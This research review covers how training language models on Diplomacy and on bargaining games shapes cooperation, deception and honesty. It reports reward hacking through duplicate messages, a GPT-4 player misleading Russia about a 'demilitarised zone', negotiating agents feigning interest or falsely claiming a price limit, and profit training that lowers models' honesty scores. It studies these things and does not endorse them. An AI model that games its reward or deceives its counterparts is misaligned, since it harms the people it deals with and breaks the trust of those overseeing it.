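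The suggestion most relevant to this report's central question was that the model had come to propose pacts while secretly planning to attack the same powers. Giving the judge this hint raised its accuracy by 26.7 points, but chance could easily have produced that gain (p = 0.653). Volunteers told to look for growing deception chose the later excerpt only 25% of the time, worse than guessing. The run is therefore not evidence that training taught the model double-dealing or made it more honest. The payoffs above still give reason to expect more betrayal if training had continued until France had to take centres from its neighbours.

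The clearest case of learning from the reward came late in training, when the model began sending duplicate messages, which earned 0.02 each. This is reward hacking, in which a system raises its score in a way its designers did not intend. The model also began writing duplicate entries in its private diary, which earned nothing. Yan and colleagues conclude that reward hacking can spread to similar actions that bring no reward. GRPO may explain this, since it reinforced everything in a high-scoring game, and a game full of repeated messages could easily contain repeated diary entries too. Training also had no penalty for drifting away from the original model, like the one that had kept Diplodocus close to human play.

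Some of the learning had nothing to do with diplomacy. The clearest difference between the successful run and the stalled one was that the model learned to use the command that ends a phase only in the successful run. The relevant feature separated the runs at step 6, three steps before their rewards diverged. A rising reward in a complicated environment can partly reflect a model learning to operate the software.

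The researchers also tested whether the habits were useful by describing ten of them, with examples, in the prompt of an untrained Qwen3 playing France. Its average score rose from 38.20 to 43.65. They report a p-value of 0.006 for ten games with the prompt and ten without. If the spreads they give are standard deviations, that p-value is consistent with twenty games in each group, while ten in each would give a value closer to 0.06. The improvement is promising but uncertain. The prompt also combined pacts and reciprocal offers with threats and ultimatums, so the test doesn't show whether cooperation or intimidation raised the score.

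Good Start Labs has a commercial stake in such results. Every's *Our New Incubation Raised $3.6 Million to Teach AIs to Play Games* (2025) announced that the company would produce training data for leading AI developers. Good Start Labs has since claimed that Diplomacy training also improved a model's scores on customer-support tests.

### Training on people's messages, or on moves alone

*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) begins with about 4,000 games between people. A language model labelled eight tactics in the players' messages, including discussing moves, giving reasons, building rapport, apologising and reassuring. Players who used any of these tactics more in a given year tended to gain more centres that year. The correlation was strongest for discussing moves (0.24), followed by building rapport (0.20). Eventual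 winners also used the tactics more often than losers.

This doesn't show that the tactics cause success. People who wrote more sentences used more of every tactic, so the results may partly reflect effort. A player whose alliance is going well also has more to discuss. The links are also modest. Programs that used the tactics to predict whether a player would gain centres were right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

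Li and colleagues then had three small models reply to messages in 1,000 situations from human games. All three offered fewer personal thoughts and less reassurance than people did. The model whose style differed most from people's had earlier been trained mainly on reasoning in mathematics and code. The researchers next trained the models to imitate 18,420 human messages, chosen because the writer's side was gaining centres at the time. The models' style became more like people's, especially in rapport, compliments and apologies. The researchers did not test whether the models played better.

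Choosing which messages to train on works much like setting a reward. If messages are selected because their writers gained a centre, a warm message to an ally counts as a good example even when the writer took the centre from that ally. Training on such messages can teach a model to sound trustworthy without giving it any reason to be trustworthy. Selecting messages from the same games because their writers kept the promises in them would instead favour reliable promises.

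*DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to play no-press Diplomacy, in which players exchange no messages. The main difficulty there is the number of possible combinations of orders, which can exceed 10⁶⁴ in a single turn. DipLLM chooses an order for one unit at a time, taking into account the orders it has already chosen. To produce training data, the researchers had the older program DipNet play games and used a search to estimate the value of each set of orders. They then trained the language model towards a policy that balanced expected score against closeness to human play, as Diplodocus had done.

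DipLLM played better because of both its special training and choosing its orders separately. Against six copies of DipNet, one copy of DipLLM averaged 29.4% of the points. It averaged 9.9% without the training, and under 1% when it had to choose all its orders at once, even after training. In games among a mixture of programs, DipLLM won 22.3% of the time and Cicero 20.5%, with neither using search during the games. Xu and colleagues say they used only 1.5% as much training data as Cicero, though they estimated Cicero's amount from the computing hardware it used.

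DipLLM also learned to mislead. In one game, it played England against Cicero's France. Two of its armies tied down French forces while its fleets attacked a weakly defended sea region to the west, and within a few turns England had conquered France. The feint broke no promise, because neither side could make one. A model trained this way gets practice in anticipating others and attacking where they are weak, but not in making or keeping agreements.

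These projects share a board, a history and a theme of diplomacy, but one taught a model to claim territory and repeat its messages, another to sound more like successful human players, and the third to choose strong moves without exchanging messages. In each case, the main lesson followed from what the training counted as success. The theme probably influenced some of the models' style, since no part of the reward encouraged Napoleonic titles. None of the three projects counted keeping a promise as a success in itself, so a model could learn to keep its word only where doing so helped with something else.

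## Can the rules be changed so that keeping the peace pays?

If a model learns to do whatever its training rewards, a designer who wants peaceful behaviour can change the rewards. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) does this by giving players of the board game Diplomacy points for disarming. Other researchers have kept the usual goal but made agreements binding or had players punish anyone who breaks them.

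### What is wrong with the standard game

Mukobi and colleagues set three requirements for an environment meant to measure or train cooperative capabilities:

- **Room for gains to all.** Everyone can do better by working together, and each player has a selfish reason to take part. Formally, some Nash equilibria are better for everyone than others, and reaching the better ones takes real cooperative skill.
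- **Skill that favours cooperation.** Playing well depends more on abilities that help all the players than on betraying some of them or ganging up on outsiders.
- **Real bargaining problems.** Several efficient and stable outcomes exist, the players disagree about which is best, and if they cannot settle on one, they may all end up worse off.

Standard Diplomacy is zero-sum as a whole, so no outcome is better for everyone than another, and a skilled player puts much of their effort into deceiving and obstructing others. Allies bargain over how to divide a conquest, but the seven players as a group lose nothing if talks collapse.

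A simple fix would be to end the game after a fixed number of years and score each player by the square root of its number of centres. A player with four centres would then gain 0.24 points by capturing one and lose 0.27 by losing one, so a war with even odds would not be worth starting. Mukobi and colleagues decided against this kind of scoring because they expected players to occupy the unowned centres and then sit still, which takes little cooperative skill.

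### Points for disarming

In Welfare Diplomacy, each player scores its number of supply centres minus its number of military units every Winter. The game ends after a fixed number of years with no winner, and each player tries to collect as many points as it can. Players may keep fewer units than their centres could support. A player with five centres and three units scores 5 − 3 = 2 that year. If it disbands all three units, it scores 5, but its neighbours can then take its centres unopposed.

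Suppose two neighbours each have five centres and three units, and five Winters remain, including this one. They agree to disband all their units now. One keeps its units instead, seizes three of the other's centres next year and the last two the year after, and then disarms. The table gives each side's total if nobody else intervenes.

| | First neighbour | Second neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| **Both disarm now** | 25 | 25 |
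| **Both stay armed, and neither attacks** | 10 | 10 |
| **Only the first disarms, and the second attacks** | 7 | 37 |

These totals are in the same order as the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Capturing a centre only moves points from one player to another, as in the standard game, but keeping an army uses up points, so the two players together do better under peace. Their combined total falls from 50 to 44 because the attacker keeps three units for two years longer than it agreed to. These lost points play the same part as the losses from fighting in Fearon's account, since a deal can save them.

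### When can disarmament last?

Mukobi and colleagues prove that selfish players can sustain peace on a simplified board. Six or more players each start with one unit in a home centre, next to an unowned centre, and all the unowned centres border one another. Under the plan, every player takes the neighbouring centre on the first turn, waits until the Winter of an agreed year, and then disbands. If a player breaks from the plan, the others seize enough of its centres to make doing so unprofitable.

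A player with two centres scores 1 point a year while it keeps its unit and 2 points a year afterwards. In a ten-year game, each player gets 20 points if everyone disarms in the first year, 16 if they disarm in the fifth and 11 if they wait until the tenth. According to the theorem, the plan is a Nash equilibrium whichever year the players agree on, except the third from last, and disarming a year earlier is always better for everyone.

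The exception depends on how much time is left. If everyone disarms in the eighth year of ten, a cheat has two years to capture undefended centres, and the others don't have time to retaliate. If they disarm in the ninth year, the cheat has only one year, and its captures at best make up for the points it gave up by keeping or building units.

The most profitable peace, in which everyone disarms in the first year, also takes the most skill to protect, which is what Mukobi and colleagues wanted from the game. If the players all stay armed until the last Winter, the only tempting way to break the plan is to disband early, and armed neighbours can easily punish that by taking the empty centres. If they all disarm in the first year, a cheat can rebuild while nobody else has an army, and the others then have to notice, rebuild and coordinate an attack on the cheat.

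The theorem shows that peace can be stable, but it doesn't show that players will find it. It covers only deviations by a single player, so it doesn't rule out a profitable attack by two players together. It also doesn't show that players would still want to punish someone who had cheated. Mukobi and colleagues only conjecture that similar equilibria exist on the full map.

The game also creates bargaining problems. If a seventh player joins the simplified board and has to share a neighbouring centre with another player, there are two efficient ways to keep the peace, one better for the newcomer and one better for the player sharing the centre. On the real map, Austria, Italy, Russia and Turkey probably face a larger version of this problem over Serbia, Greece, Rumania and Bulgaria.

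The known final year could be a weakness. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), language models repeatedly chose between attacking and doing nothing, and any attack ended the game. When the models knew how many rounds there would be, conflict broke out in every game. Mukobi and colleagues asked Diplomacy players about the new rules. The players, none of whom had tried the variant, expected betrayals near the end and thought it extremely unlikely that all seven powers would make an early agreement and keep it. A designer could easily make the end unpredictable, for instance by drawing lots each year to decide whether the game continues.

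### The 2023 models kept the peace but could not defend it

Mukobi and colleagues had six language models play Welfare Diplomacy without training them for it. The models dated from 2023 or earlier, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. Games lasted ten in-game years, with three rounds of messages per turn, and the same model usually played all seven powers. Long prompts made the games expensive, so the researchers ran only five per condition.

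The researchers measured joint welfare by the geometric mean of the powers' yearly points, which is zero if even one power scores nothing. As an ideal for comparison, they wrote a program in which every power takes five centres, except Italy with four, and disbands all its units at the end of the first year. GPT-4 came closest to this ideal. Claude 2.0 also did better than a program that gave random orders, but many of the other models did not. The high joint welfare that Mukobi and colleagues report therefore came mostly from two models. Welfare tended to rise when players could exchange more messages.

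Copies of GPT-4 seized far fewer centres from each other in Welfare Diplomacy than in the standard game. In one standard game, Austria told Russia that moving its army would make Galicia a demilitarised zone, but the army was heading into Russian territory. In the five Welfare Diplomacy games that the researchers read closely, GPT-4 took unowned centres, soon began to disband its units and never considered attacking.

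The new rules changed how GPT-4 behaved, but perhaps not because it had worked out the payoffs. The players wrote constantly about peace and "citizen welfare", but never mentioned attacking disarmed neighbours or guarding against them. They may have played the part that the rules suggested, much as the models in Downes and colleagues' study followed a story about shared supplies. In the theorem, by contrast, peace lasts because players who cheat can expect punishment.

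To test whether the agents could defend their peace, the researchers added an exploiter. It played like GPT-4 until three years had passed or the other players were down to ten units in total. It then switched to a program that had learned to conquer in the standard game. Once it held more than ten centres, or only two years remained, it went back to playing like GPT-4, disarming and collecting points.

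A single exploiter did much better than it would have by keeping the peace. The researchers ran five games, each with a different power as the exploiter, and reported the largest gain, so a typical gain may be smaller. When two exploiters played, they had to share the conquests, and the less successful one gained less than a single exploiter did.

The victims' messages and private reasoning show why the exploiter succeeded. After Germany captured one of England's home centres, England was still pleased that all the powers, Germany included, were "upholding non-aggression pacts". Austria noticed Germany's aggression, worried about it and disbanded its only unit anyway. In another game, Russia took all of Turkey's centres, yet Turkey remained "optimistic about our collective commitment to peace and welfare". The victims hardly ever tried to organise a joint defence.

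*DSGBench* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) later included the game among six strategy games for comparing language-model agents. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae, 2026) used it to study how translation errors affect cooperation. Seven copies of Gemma 4 played four-year games in which four powers wrote in English and three in German, French or Arabic, with a translation model between the groups. In games where everyone shared a language, welfare was higher when players could exchange meaningful messages than when they sent none or random ones. With translation, welfare stayed fairly stable, but the number of failed orders and clashes varied more. In 46 cases a translator turned "disarmament" into its opposite, and games with more of these errors tended to have more clashes.

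Apparently no one has published a study that trains a model on Welfare Diplomacy, so the suggestion that it would be better for training than the standard game remains untested. The exploiter's success is a reason for caution, because a model trained against opponents as trusting as these would earn the highest reward by posing as peaceful, conquering its neighbours and then disarming. The scoring rewards peace, but training will favour it only if the other players can keep betrayal from earning a higher score.

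### Contracts, and grudges against those who break them

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, studied how players could make agreements in standard Diplomacy. They started with programs that had learned to play without messages and gave them a way to agree on contracts for the next turn. Under a peace contract, neither side attacks the other's units or centres or helps anyone else do so. A more detailed contract fixes the orders for every unit on both sides.

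To choose a detailed contract, a program simulates the next turn under many possible deals and applies the Nash bargaining solution. For each deal, it estimates how much each side's chance of winning would rise compared with having no deal, and multiplies the two gains. If one deal would raise the two players' chances by 6 percentage points and half a point, and another by 3 points and 2 points, the products are 3 and 6. The program therefore chooses the second deal, which its partner is also more likely to accept. The estimate of what happens without a deal includes the deals that each side might make with somebody else.

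When contracts were binding, programs that could make detailed ones won up to 2.49 times as often as programs that could not negotiate. Peace contracts gave a smaller advantage, of up to 56%. These gains meant fewer wins for the players who were left out, because the game was still zero-sum.

The researchers then let some programs break their contracts. The more effective cheat assumed that its partner would keep the deal and looked for the best orders against a partner who did. These cheats won two to three times as often as the honest negotiators. Honest programs tried two defences. Some stopped negotiating with anyone who had broken a contract with them, which greatly reduced the cheats' advantage and sometimes removed it. Others imposed sanctions, which meant that for the rest of the game they chose orders to maximise

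own chance of winning − cheat's chance of winning

Suppose one set of orders leaves the punisher with a 20% chance of winning and the cheat with 25%, while another leaves them with 17% and 12%. The punisher's chance minus the cheat's is −5 points under the first set and 5 under the second, so the punisher chooses the second. It gives up 3 points of its own chance to take 13 from the cheat. When most players were willing to do this, cheats won less often than punishers.

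A cheat might respond by choosing more carefully when to break a contract. Kramár and colleagues therefore built an agent that kept every contract until breaking one would bring a large enough immediate gain and the other players were too weak to retaliate effectively. They tuned both thresholds over many games against six punishers.

| | With peace contracts | With detailed contracts |
|---|---|---|
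| **Contracts that the tuned cheat kept** | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| **Its advantage in wins over the punishers** | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| **Average turn on which it first cheated** | 82 | 93 |
| **Average length of the games in which it cheated** | 101 turns | 110 turns |

Sanctions therefore made the cheating program almost entirely honest, although it was not designed to value honesty. This is the best evidence so far that other players' responses can make it advantageous to keep promises, even in a zero-sum game. But counting kept promises would be a misleading measure, because the program would look nearly perfect even though it won more than half of the games in which it cheated. For an agent with real power, the rare cases in which nobody can retaliate may matter most.

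Punishing a cheat also hurts the punisher. Each player would do better to leave the punishing to others, so a population that keeps learning may gradually stop doing it. Kramár and colleagues found that the arrangement was close to an equilibrium but not fully stable. DeepMind's *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, a summary of the study for general readers, suggests that players may also need to meet again in later games or carry reputations with them. Punishment is also close to what Macé and colleagues call spite, since a punisher treats the cheat's loss as its own gain. A developer who trained a model to punish would have to make sure that it punished only broken promises.

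These programs had an easier task than language models would. Their contracts listed exact moves, so everyone could see whether a player had kept a contract. A promise such as "I'll help if anyone attacks you" leaves far more room for dispute, and a player who punishes another for an honest misunderstanding could start the conflict that sanctions were meant to prevent.

### Comparing ways to sustain cooperation

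*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several arrangements on more recent language models, namely GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma, in every possible pairing or group. The prompt told each model to maximise its own points, so the study tested whether the rules could make selfish players cooperate.

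In mediation, players can let a third party choose for them, and they know its plan in advance. Suppose a mediator in Ann and Ben's prisoner's dilemma cooperates on behalf of both if both delegate, but defects on behalf of a player who delegates alone. If Ben delegates, Ann gets 3 by delegating too and at most 1 by playing for herself.

A contract changes the payoffs instead. For example, Ann and Ben could both sign one that requires anyone who defects against a cooperator to give the cooperator 3 points.

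| | Ben: cooperate | Ben: defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: cooperate** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **Ann: defect** | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

Ann and Ben now each do better by cooperating, whatever the other does. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* gives the example of roommates who agree that whoever fails to clean up pays for the next cleaning service.

In the experiment, the models had to design these arrangements themselves. Each proposed a mediator or a contract, the players voted, and each player then decided whether to use the winning proposal. The other arrangements were repetition, in which the same players have an 80% chance of meeting again after each round, and reputation, in which players change partners every round but can see how a new partner has behaved. In the table, a payoff of 0% is what players get if everyone defects, and 100% is what they get if everyone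 cooperates. The last column shows the calculated results if users gradually switch to whichever models earn the most.

| | Average payoff | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| **No arrangement** | 7% | 2% |
| **Reputation, with the partner's record only** | 32% | – |
| **Reputation, with earlier partners' records too** | 23% | – |
| **Repetition** | 59% | 99% |
| **Mediation** | 70% | 100% |
| **Contracts** | 80% | 100% |

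Without any arrangement, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected almost all the time. The order of the last three rows is uncertain because there were only four dilemmas, but all three arrangements worked much better than reputation. The gap is surprising because Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under repetition, mediation and contracts, and under reputation too if players can see the fuller records. Everyone defecting is also an equilibrium under all four, so the models still have to find the cooperative one.

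Training may help most with how models respond to a partner's reputation. The models cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record, and more information about past partners seemed to make things worse. An agent that deals with many strangers will often have only such records to judge them by.

The last column is encouraging for training agents in these settings. Without an arrangement, pressure to earn more drives out the models that cooperate, but with repetition, mediation or contracts, it drives out the ones that defect. However, the calculation only changes how common each existing model is. Tewolde and colleagues did not test models trained for these games, and such models might find new ways to exploit the rules.

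Contracts also didn't guarantee a fair division, so an agent still has to judge whether to sign one. Under contracts, the Gemini version without reasoning averaged 114% of the full-cooperation payoff, and averaging above 100% in these games is possible only at someone else's expense. GPT-4o averaged only 45% and Claude 56%, and Tewolde and colleagues remark that Claude was sometimes too nice.

### What if nobody enforces the rules?

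One objection is that these results depend on a program that awards points for disarming, shows every army to every player and collects every payment. An agent that learned to cooperate under these rules might stop when they are removed. The models in *CoopEval* earned 80% of the full-cooperation payoff with contracts but 7% without them, and honest negotiators in Diplomacy lost heavily once other players could break deals.

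How serious this problem is depends on where the agents will work. Companies already sign enforceable contracts and can pay each other compensation, so agents that buy and sell for them could use similar arrangements to those in *CoopEval*. A marketplace for AI agents could also build in mediators or records of past conduct. As the Cooperative AI Foundation points out, these arrangements don't require an agent to care about anyone else's welfare. Where they are available, they may be easier to provide and check than a cooperative disposition would be to train and check. However, Tewolde and colleagues note that payments between players often aren't possible, for example when someone is emotionally attached to the thing in dispute.

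The objection is much stronger between states. Welfare Diplomacy reflects one real incentive, since a government that spends less on its army can spend more on its people. But players in the game can easily see who has disarmed. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) summarises research by the political scientists Coe and Vaynman on why real arms control is so rare. Inspections thorough enough to prove that a state is complying may also endanger its security by revealing secrets, and the state may then prefer an arms race. If states let AI models make military decisions, they would also need to know how each other's models would behave in a crisis. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, no current method can verify that a model will not escalate catastrophically.

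Changing the training environment could address part of this objection. A version of Welfare Diplomacy could hide some units and let players negotiate inspections that reveal where their defences are weak. Contracts could be binding in some games, breakable in others and ambiguous in a few, so an agent would have to work out how far it could rely on a promise before disarming. Nobody appears to have trained a language model this way.

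## What does training on bargaining do to honesty and joint gains?

Bargaining over goods and contracts is narrower than Diplomacy, but researchers can score it more exactly. They set each side's limits in advance, so they know what each side gained and whether it told the truth about those limits.

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) studied a game in which two players divide a few books, hats and balls. Each player's private values for the items added up to 10 points, and both players got nothing if they failed to agree. The researchers trained a small network to imitate 5,808 conversations between people, then rewarded it for its own score in games against a fixed copy of the imitator. Some agents learned to feign interest in a worthless item so they could later "compromise" by giving it up. The strongest version also simulated how the conversation might continue before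 sending each message. When it reached a deal with a person, the two sides' combined score averaged 15.1 points, compared with 13.8 for the imitator. But it reached a deal in only 57% of games, compared with the imitator's 77%, so its average combined score over all games was lower, at 8.8 points compared with 10.5.

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, gave the same game to GPT-3.5 and varied the reward:

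own score + *w* × other player's score

The game is fully cooperative when *w* is 1 and zero-sum when *w* is −1. When *w* is 0, each player is rewarded only for its own score. The model played 500 games against itself, trained on the transcripts with above-average rewards, and repeated this up to ten times.

| Before → after training | Own score only (*w* = 0) | Joint score (*w* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
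| **Average reward against itself** | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.7 → 12.1 |
| **Average reward with people** | 0.8 → 4.9 | 4.6 → 11.6 |
| **Games with people that ended in a deal** | 13% → 77% | 33% → 64% |
| **False or inconsistent messages in self-play** | 27% → 6% | 24% → 4% |

In the zero-sum version, the model did not improve against anyone but itself.

Training GPT-3.5 on its own score seems to have made it more honest, whereas the 2017 agents had learned to deceive, but much of the improvement was probably greater competence. The last row counts impossible proposals and contradictions as well as lies about an item's value, and the untrained model often invented items or forgot its own values. Liao and colleagues attribute almost all of the higher scores to completing more games, and in games with people the deals themselves did not improve as training went on.

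Models in more recent studies usually reach a deal without any training. They have less to gain from learning the rules, so rewarding them for their own score pushes them more strongly towards better trades or towards a larger share at the other side's expense.

### A trade that enlarges the total

When two parties bargain only over a price, they can increase their combined gain only by closing a worthwhile deal that would otherwise have failed. Changing the price just moves money between them. If they bargain over several issues, they can also gain by each giving way on what matters less to them.

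Suppose a buyer and a seller have to settle a delivery date and a guarantee, and both get 0 points if they don't agree. The buyer gets 80 points for fast delivery and 20 for a long guarantee. The seller gets 30 points for slow delivery and 70 for a short guarantee. A compromise on either issue gives each side half its points for that issue.

| Deal | Buyer | Seller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Compromise on both issues** | 50 | 50 | 100 |
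| **Fast delivery, short guarantee** | 80 | 70 | 150 |
| **Slow delivery, long guarantee** | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| **Compromise on delivery, short guarantee** | 40 | 85 | 125 |

Fast delivery with a short guarantee is better for both sides than compromising on everything. To find that deal, each side needs to know which issue matters more to the other, so honesty helps. But the seller can do even better by pretending that slow delivery is vital to it. If the buyer believes this and accepts the deal in the last row, the seller gets 85 instead of 70, while the buyer loses 40.

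The deal in the last row is still Pareto-efficient, so a researcher who counted only Pareto-efficient deals would miss the damage. Adding up both sides' points reveals it, though the total is meaningful only if a point is worth about the same to each side.

### Training a model on its own profit

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) directly tested how training for profit affects honesty. The models haggled over everyday goods such as a kilogram of rice. The seller had a minimum price and the buyer a maximum. In each round, both sent a message and a price at the same time. If the buyer's bid was at least as high as the seller's ask, they traded at the midpoint. If they had not traded after six rounds, both got nothing.

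Suppose the seller's limit is $1.60 and the buyer's is $2.60, which leaves a surplus of $1.00 to share. If the buyer bids $2.20 and the seller asks $2.00, they trade at the midpoint, $2.10, and gain 50 cents each. Every 10 cents the buyer takes off its bid lowers the price by 5 cents, but if it bids $2.00 and the seller asks for even a cent more, there is no trade that round.

The researchers varied what each side knew:

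- **Full information:** both sides know both limits.
- **Seller unaware:** the buyer knows both limits, and the seller knows only its own.
- **Buyer unaware:** the seller knows both limits, and the buyer knows only its own.
- **Both unaware:** each side knows only its own limit.

When a side did not know the other's limit, it still knew the range the limit came from. For rice, the seller's limit was between $1.20 and $2.10, and the buyer's was between $2.10 and $3.00. Either side could therefore work out that a price of $2.10 was within both limits in every trial. This made every failed deal avoidable, which is not always the case when bargainers have private information.

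An AI judge, GPT-5.2, saw both limits and the whole conversation. It rated how honest each side was about its own limit, from 0 to 4:

- **0:** tells outright lies.
- **1:** misleads with statements that are technically true.
- **2:** withholds information that would hurt its interests, without lying.
- **3:** is transparent while still pursuing its own interests.
- **4:** is fully helpful, even against its own interests.

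Five untrained models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each played both sides. They reached deals in at least 97.5% of trials under every condition, but when only one side knew both limits, that side's honesty score averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. In one trial, a seller whose limit was $1.29 called $1.95 a "fair price". Many people would consider that ordinary haggling, so a score near 1 does not always mean serious deceit.

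Misleading the other side didn't win a larger share of the surplus. In theory, the better-informed side should get most of it, but the less-informed side got more with all five models. When only the seller knew both limits, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 70% of the surplus as the buyer and 29% as the seller. The less-informed side usually opened with a price the other could not accept, and it still got more of the surplus after conceding a lot. The better-informed side opened more modestly and settled.

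The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with its reasoning switched off. The reward was the model's share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal. The model trained as either the buyer or the seller, knowing both sides' limits, against a fixed, untrained copy of itself. The researchers used GRPO, which Good Start Labs had used for Diplomacy, and a variant called CISPO.

| | Trained as buyer | Trained as seller |
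|---|---|---|
| **Price shift in its favour, as a share of the surplus** | 0.45 to 0.46 | 0.35 to 0.47 |
| **Change in its honesty score** | −0.35 to −0.36 | −0.44 to −0.72 |

The untrained model averaged about 2 for honesty, so the least honest seller moved most of the way from withholding information to misleading. Its score fell further, by 0.85, when neither side knew the other's limit. The reward had no term for deception, and a small training penalty for drifting from the original model did not prevent the change. Honesty also fell for goods costing up to $10,000, although the model had practised only on cheap ones.

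On average, buyers facing the CISPO-trained seller paid slightly more than their maximum. A trade requires a bid at least as high as the price, so these buyers must often have bid above that maximum. A competent buyer would have refused, so part of the seller's success came from a weak opponent. Training also lowered the share of the seller's negotiations that ended in a deal by 28 percentage points, although a deal could have benefited both sides in every negotiation.

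Training a single model in both roles, by having it play against itself, did not restore the balance, and the model became much more aggressive as a seller than as a buyer. Total welfare, which here equals the share of deals closed, fell by up to 0.14, with the largest loss when the jointly trained model sold to an untrained buyer. When it played both sides, the largest loss was about 0.08. In those games, with neither side knowing the other's limit, the seller's honesty fell by 0.24 to 0.43, while the buyer became slightly more trusting.

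It is less clear how much the dishonesty contributed to the profits. When the researchers removed the messages and left only the prices, the CISPO-trained buyer lost almost all of its advantage in the condition it had trained for, but the GRPO-trained buyer kept its advantage. The CISPO-trained seller still got high prices without messages, but the share of deals it closed fell from 76% to 30%. In one example from joint training, the messages were almost identical pleasantries before and after training, and only the prices became extreme. The judge may therefore have scored some hard bargaining as dishonesty.

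Miceli-Barone and colleagues checked their AI judge, GPT-5.2, more carefully than most studies do. A second AI judge, GLM 5.2, rated all 11,760 relevant trials and ranked the experiments by honesty in nearly the same order. The two judges agreed less on individual conversations, and when one of the researchers rated 20 trials by hand, the scores matched GPT-5.2's only 27% of the time. AI judges had disagreed on most of those 20 trials, so that figure exaggerates how unreliable the scores are. The direction of the change in honesty is fairly secure, but its exact size remains uncertain.

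The result may also not extend to larger models or repeated negotiations. The researchers trained one small model without reasoning, and a larger one might find profitable strategies that involve less lying, or more convincing lies. Every negotiation was a one-off. In repeated dealings, a buyer who felt cheated could refuse to come back, so the same reward might favour more honesty.

### Walking away from a bad deal

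Negotiators sometimes have to refuse a deal because no price suits both sides. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) included such cases in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*. They first trained two Qwen3 models to imitate negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1, then rewarded them for their results against a fixed GPT-4.1. A profitable deal earned the model its share of the surplus, while refusing or making a deal at a loss earned zero. The model could also earn up to 1.5 for correctly formatted commands and consistent offers.

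| | Before training | After imitation | After reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Smaller model's share of the surplus, as buyer** | 22.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| **Worthwhile deals the larger model closed, as seller** | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |
| **Smaller model sells at a loss to GPT-4.1** | 4.0% | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| **Smaller model sells at a loss to o3-mini** | 4.0% | 0.25% | 6.5% |

The last two rows cover only cases in which no price suited both sides.

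The models first learned from imitation to hold out for good terms, then learned from the reward to close deals. If a seller whose goods cost $50 is offered $45, accepting and refusing both earn zero reward, so training doesn't discourage selling at a loss. When a profitable deal is possible, only closing it earns a reward, and the resulting habit of accepting can spread to cases where the model should refuse.

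This explanation is plausible, but Bergemann and colleagues did not compare their reward with one that penalised losses. The larger model (14 billion parameters) also sold at a loss in no more than 0.25% of these cases at any stage. The smaller model (8 billion) mostly lost the caution it had learned from imitation. It did worse than before any training only against o3-mini, which was not used in its training.

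In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to buy products from a fixed copy of itself, while software stopped the seller from selling below cost. The reward was the buyer's share of the available savings, or zero if there was no deal. Any offer above the buyer's budget ended the negotiation with a reward of −1.

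The share of negotiations with an over-budget offer fell from 10.4% to 0.1%. The fall came within the first few training steps, which suggests that the problem Bergemann and colleagues found can be fixed with little training, although there was no comparison run without the penalty. The buyer's share of the savings in completed deals rose from 24% to 84%, and the buyer closed 92% of worthwhile deals, up from 73%.

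The buyer's tactics changed several times during training. It first learned to open with very low offers, until sellers began walking away. It then raised its opening offers and closed more deals. Later it lowered them again but kept sellers talking and still closed about 90% of deals, which the researchers credit to "sophisticated persuasive skills". In their main example, a buyer with a budget of $56 offered $30 and falsely told the seller, "I can go no higher," which worked. The study did not measure honesty, so it can't show how often the buyer won through false claims.

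It also did not measure the combined gain directly, which matters because a buyer's reward can rise while more deals that could benefit both sides fail. Against a stronger seller, GPT-5.4, the trained buyer earned an average reward of 0.41 and closed 75% of these deals, compared with 0.18 and 91% when GPT-5.4 was also the buyer.

A model can bargain hard and still close deals. In a tournament of five models not specifically trained to bargain, Bergemann and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 got the largest share of the surplus and closed the most deals. As a seller, it opened at about three times its cost and then conceded faster than any other model. But its bargaining could hurt the other side. When o3 was the buyer and no price suited both sides, GPT-4.1 sold to it at a loss in 11.5% of negotiations.

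### Who pays for the trained seller's gain?

The price studies could not show whether training teaches models to trade across issues. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (Tabacof and Joglekar, 2026) used contracts with seven to ten issues. The two sides wanted opposite things on some issues, such as price. On others, each side had its own preferences, so both could gain by trading one issue for another. Tabacof and Joglekar trained Gemma 4 models of four sizes as sellers against fixed copies of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, then tested them against two other models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra.

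The reward was the seller's own utility, from 0 for its worst possible contract to 1 for its best. Failing to reach a deal earned −0.3, and badly formatted turns and long negotiations incurred small penalties. The table compares trained sellers with untrained ones in scenarios where both reached a deal. The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the model.

| Model size and learning rate | Seller | Buyer | Both together |
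|---|---|---|---|
| **12 billion parameters, standard** | +0.065 | −0.057 | +0.008 |
| **31 billion, standard** | +0.078 | −0.072 | +0.005 |
| **12 billion, tripled** | +0.077 | −0.042 | +0.035 |
| **31 billion, tripled** | +0.080 | −0.039 | +0.042 |
| **2.3 billion, ten times the standard** | +0.105 | −0.105 | 0.000 |

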